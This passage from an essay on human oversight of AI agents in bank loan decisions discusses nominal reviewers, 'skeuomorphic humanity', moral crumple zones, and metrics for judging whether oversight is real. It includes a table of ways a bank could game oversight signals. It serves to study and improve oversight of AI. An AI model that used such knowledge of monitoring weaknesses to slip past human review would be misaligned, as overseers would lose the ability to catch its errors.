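Several purposes remain, but not all of them benefit the applicant. Keeping the clerk employed benefits the clerk, and standing in mainly benefits the bank. Explaining the decision does benefit the applicant. Crootof and colleagues point out that the clerk needs insight into the decision to explain it, but not the power to change it. If she has to guess at the agent's reasons, though, her explanation will be no more reliable than the agent's own.

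In the strong form of the argument from dignity, a human's involvement is itself a sign of respect, because it is degrading for a machine to settle something important about a person's life. A clerk with no power over the decision could still show some of this respect by telephoning a customer, breaking the news kindly and listening to her. But if the customer thinks she is pleading her case to someone who can help, the bank is treating her with less respect than if it had sent an honest automated letter. To avoid this, the clerk would have to say at the start that she cannot change the decision.

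In the weak form, the human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting the applicant challenge the decision. A human without authority can do very little of this. An appeal has to reach someone who can change the result, although a clerk without that power could at least pass the case on. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the AI, and argues that the central question should also include whether the person subject to the decision has the opportunity to understand and question it.

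These other purposes can therefore justify keeping a human who doesn't improve accuracy. They don't justify letting applicants believe that she does.

### Apparent and actual involvement

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate the question of whether a human has meaningful influence over a decision from whether one appears to. This gives four combinations, which the table illustrates with loans:

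| | A person can influence the decision | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | *Manifest humanity*: a clerk reviews the case and can overturn the agent | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a clerk signs whatever the agent decides |
| **No person appears to be involved** | *Faux automation*: the website promises an automated decision, but a clerk makes it | *Full automation*: the agent decides and the bank tells the applicant so |

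A skeuomorph is a feature that imitates an older design, such as the shutter sound of a phone camera that has no mechanical shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues extend the idea to people. At an American vehicle registration office, a clerk may tell a driver that he can't accept her digital insurance card or make an exception. He has no power to depart from the rules, but the driver may think a good enough argument would persuade him.

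They worry that the driver will waste her effort on someone who can't help her and may miss a real chance to contest the decision. They also worry that the public will lose the chance to debate automation, because voters who believe that clerks decide who gets a loan are unlikely to ask whether they want machines to do it.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also acknowledge that appearances can have benefits. A phone's shutter sound tells people that someone has taken a picture, and an elderly patient may feel better if a care robot seems human. People may also want a doctor to deliver a grave prognosis even if a machine produced it. Such appearances are easiest to defend when the person has nothing to contest. A loan applicant, however, may need to correct an error, and she can lose the loan if she has a false impression of who decides.

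Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that human involvement is, in practice, a matter of degree. A bank that gives its clerks forty seconds to review each refusal could truthfully claim that a person with authority reviewed every one, even if applicants received almost the same decisions as under full automation.

### Who takes the blame

A nominal overseer can also protect the organisation by taking the blame when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

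One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but they hadn't designed the control room or decided to keep the reactor running when clogged filters had repeatedly caused trouble.

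The clerk who confirmed the nurse's refusal could end up in the same position. The decision record names her, although the fault lay in the bank's failed imports. If the bank disciplined her and changed nothing else, it would keep using outdated files.

The bank should record what a clerk could see, how long she had and what she decided, so that it can judge fairly whether she is to blame. Otherwise, an applicant who is reassured by the clerk's name may be relying on someone whose main role is to take the blame.

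### What an honest signal would look like

A signal of oversight is reliable if it would change when the oversight got worse. The label "reviewed by a person" is unreliable because it would stay the same if clerks stopped reading the files. Outsiders have little other information to judge by. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, says that detailed information on human involvement in granting credit is hard to obtain.

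Compliance documents may not help much either. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with tests of how overseers perform. A bank could tick boxes for training and a stop button without finding out whether its clerks ever catch an error. Testing the clerks would show this, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another bank. They also warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept a justification that the company devised afterwards.

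A bank could publish figures instead, although it could game each of them:

| Signal | What it can reveal | How a bank could game it |
|---|---|---|
| "Reviewed by a person" | Someone opened the case | Have clerks click through every case |
| Override rate | How often clerks change the agent's proposals | Give clerks a quota, or count trivial edits |
| Detection rate on planted errors | How often clerks catch errors like those | Plant obvious errors, or warn the clerks |
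| Time per case | Whether clerks had time to read the file | Publish a misleading average, or leave files open on idle screens |
| Results of appeals | How often a second look changes the decision | Hide the appeal form, or discourage weak and strong cases alike |

An override rate of 1% could come from attentive clerks reviewing an excellent agent or bored clerks reviewing a poor one. The detection rate, which is the share of planted errors that clerks catch, helps distinguish the two, so the bank should publish both rates. An outside auditor could make the detection rate harder to manipulate by writing the planted errors, based on past complaints, and choosing when to insert them. The bank should also publish the number of planted errors, because a rate based on only a few is weak evidence.

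Time per case is easy to measure, but the average can be misleading. Suppose a bank reports that its clerks spend an average of five minutes on each of the day's 67 refusals. They might have spent 40 seconds on 60 of them and 42 minutes on each of the other seven. The median would be 40 seconds, so the bank should publish that as well.

Appeals provide evidence from real cases, but only from people who complained. If 30 of 100 appeals succeed, the original review may have been careless, or the appeals team may have received new documents. If none succeed, the original decisions may have been excellent, or the appeals team may also be approving them without scrutiny. The bank can learn more by asking an independent team to reopen a random sample of refusals that nobody contested. If the team finds 6 wrongful refusals among 200, the rate is 3%, or about 500 a year if the bank refuses roughly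 16,700 people annually. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,100 a year.

Publishing honest figures may put a bank at a disadvantage. "Our clerks caught 60 of 100 planted errors" sounds worse than a competitor's "reviewed by a person", even if the competitor's clerks would have caught 20. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, people also rated medical advice lowest when the label accurately disclosed AI's part in it. A bank that expects to lose customers this way has a reason to stay vague. Regulators could remove that reason by requiring every lender to publish the same figures from tests run by an outsider.

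### Two notices for the applicant

Few applicants will read a table of detection rates, but a bank can put the most important facts in its letter. If a loan officer reviews every proposed refusal in advance, the bank could write:

> An AI agent assessed your application and proposed to refuse it, because your debt repayments would take up 41% of your verified income. A loan officer then read the proposal and your documents. The officer could have approved the loan but agreed with the refusal. Our officers see the agent's proposal first and usually spend about five minutes on a case. In our latest test, they found 60 of the 100 errors we had planted. If anything in the figures below is wrong or missing, you can reply by 30 June and a different officer will reconsider your application.

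If a person looks at a refusal only when the applicant appeals, the letter should make that equally clear:

> An AI agent refused your application because your debt repayments would take up 41% of your verified income. No member of our staff has reviewed this decision. If you reply by 30 June, a loan officer will decide your application again, free of charge. The officer will read your documents before seeing the agent's decision and can approve the loan. You can send new documents and explain anything the agent may have misunderstood. Last year, 1,000 people asked for a review and we approved 240 of their loans.

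The bank may use these notices only if every statement and figure in them is true. The notice for review on appeal also describes a fully automated refusal, which the GDPR restricts.

The two kinds of review catch different mistakes. An officer who reviews every refusal can help people who would never appeal, but she usually has the same file as the agent. On appeal, applicants can add facts that only they know, as the nurse did when she told the bank she had already paid the furniture shop. A bank that can afford both should offer both, as the notice for prior review does.

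The bank could also use the notice for prior review to find out what reassures people. It could ask volunteers to read the letter as if they had applied, and show half of them a version in which the officers found 20 of the 100 planted errors instead of 60. If both groups were equally confident in the decision, their confidence would come from the mention of an officer and not from how well the officers catch errors.
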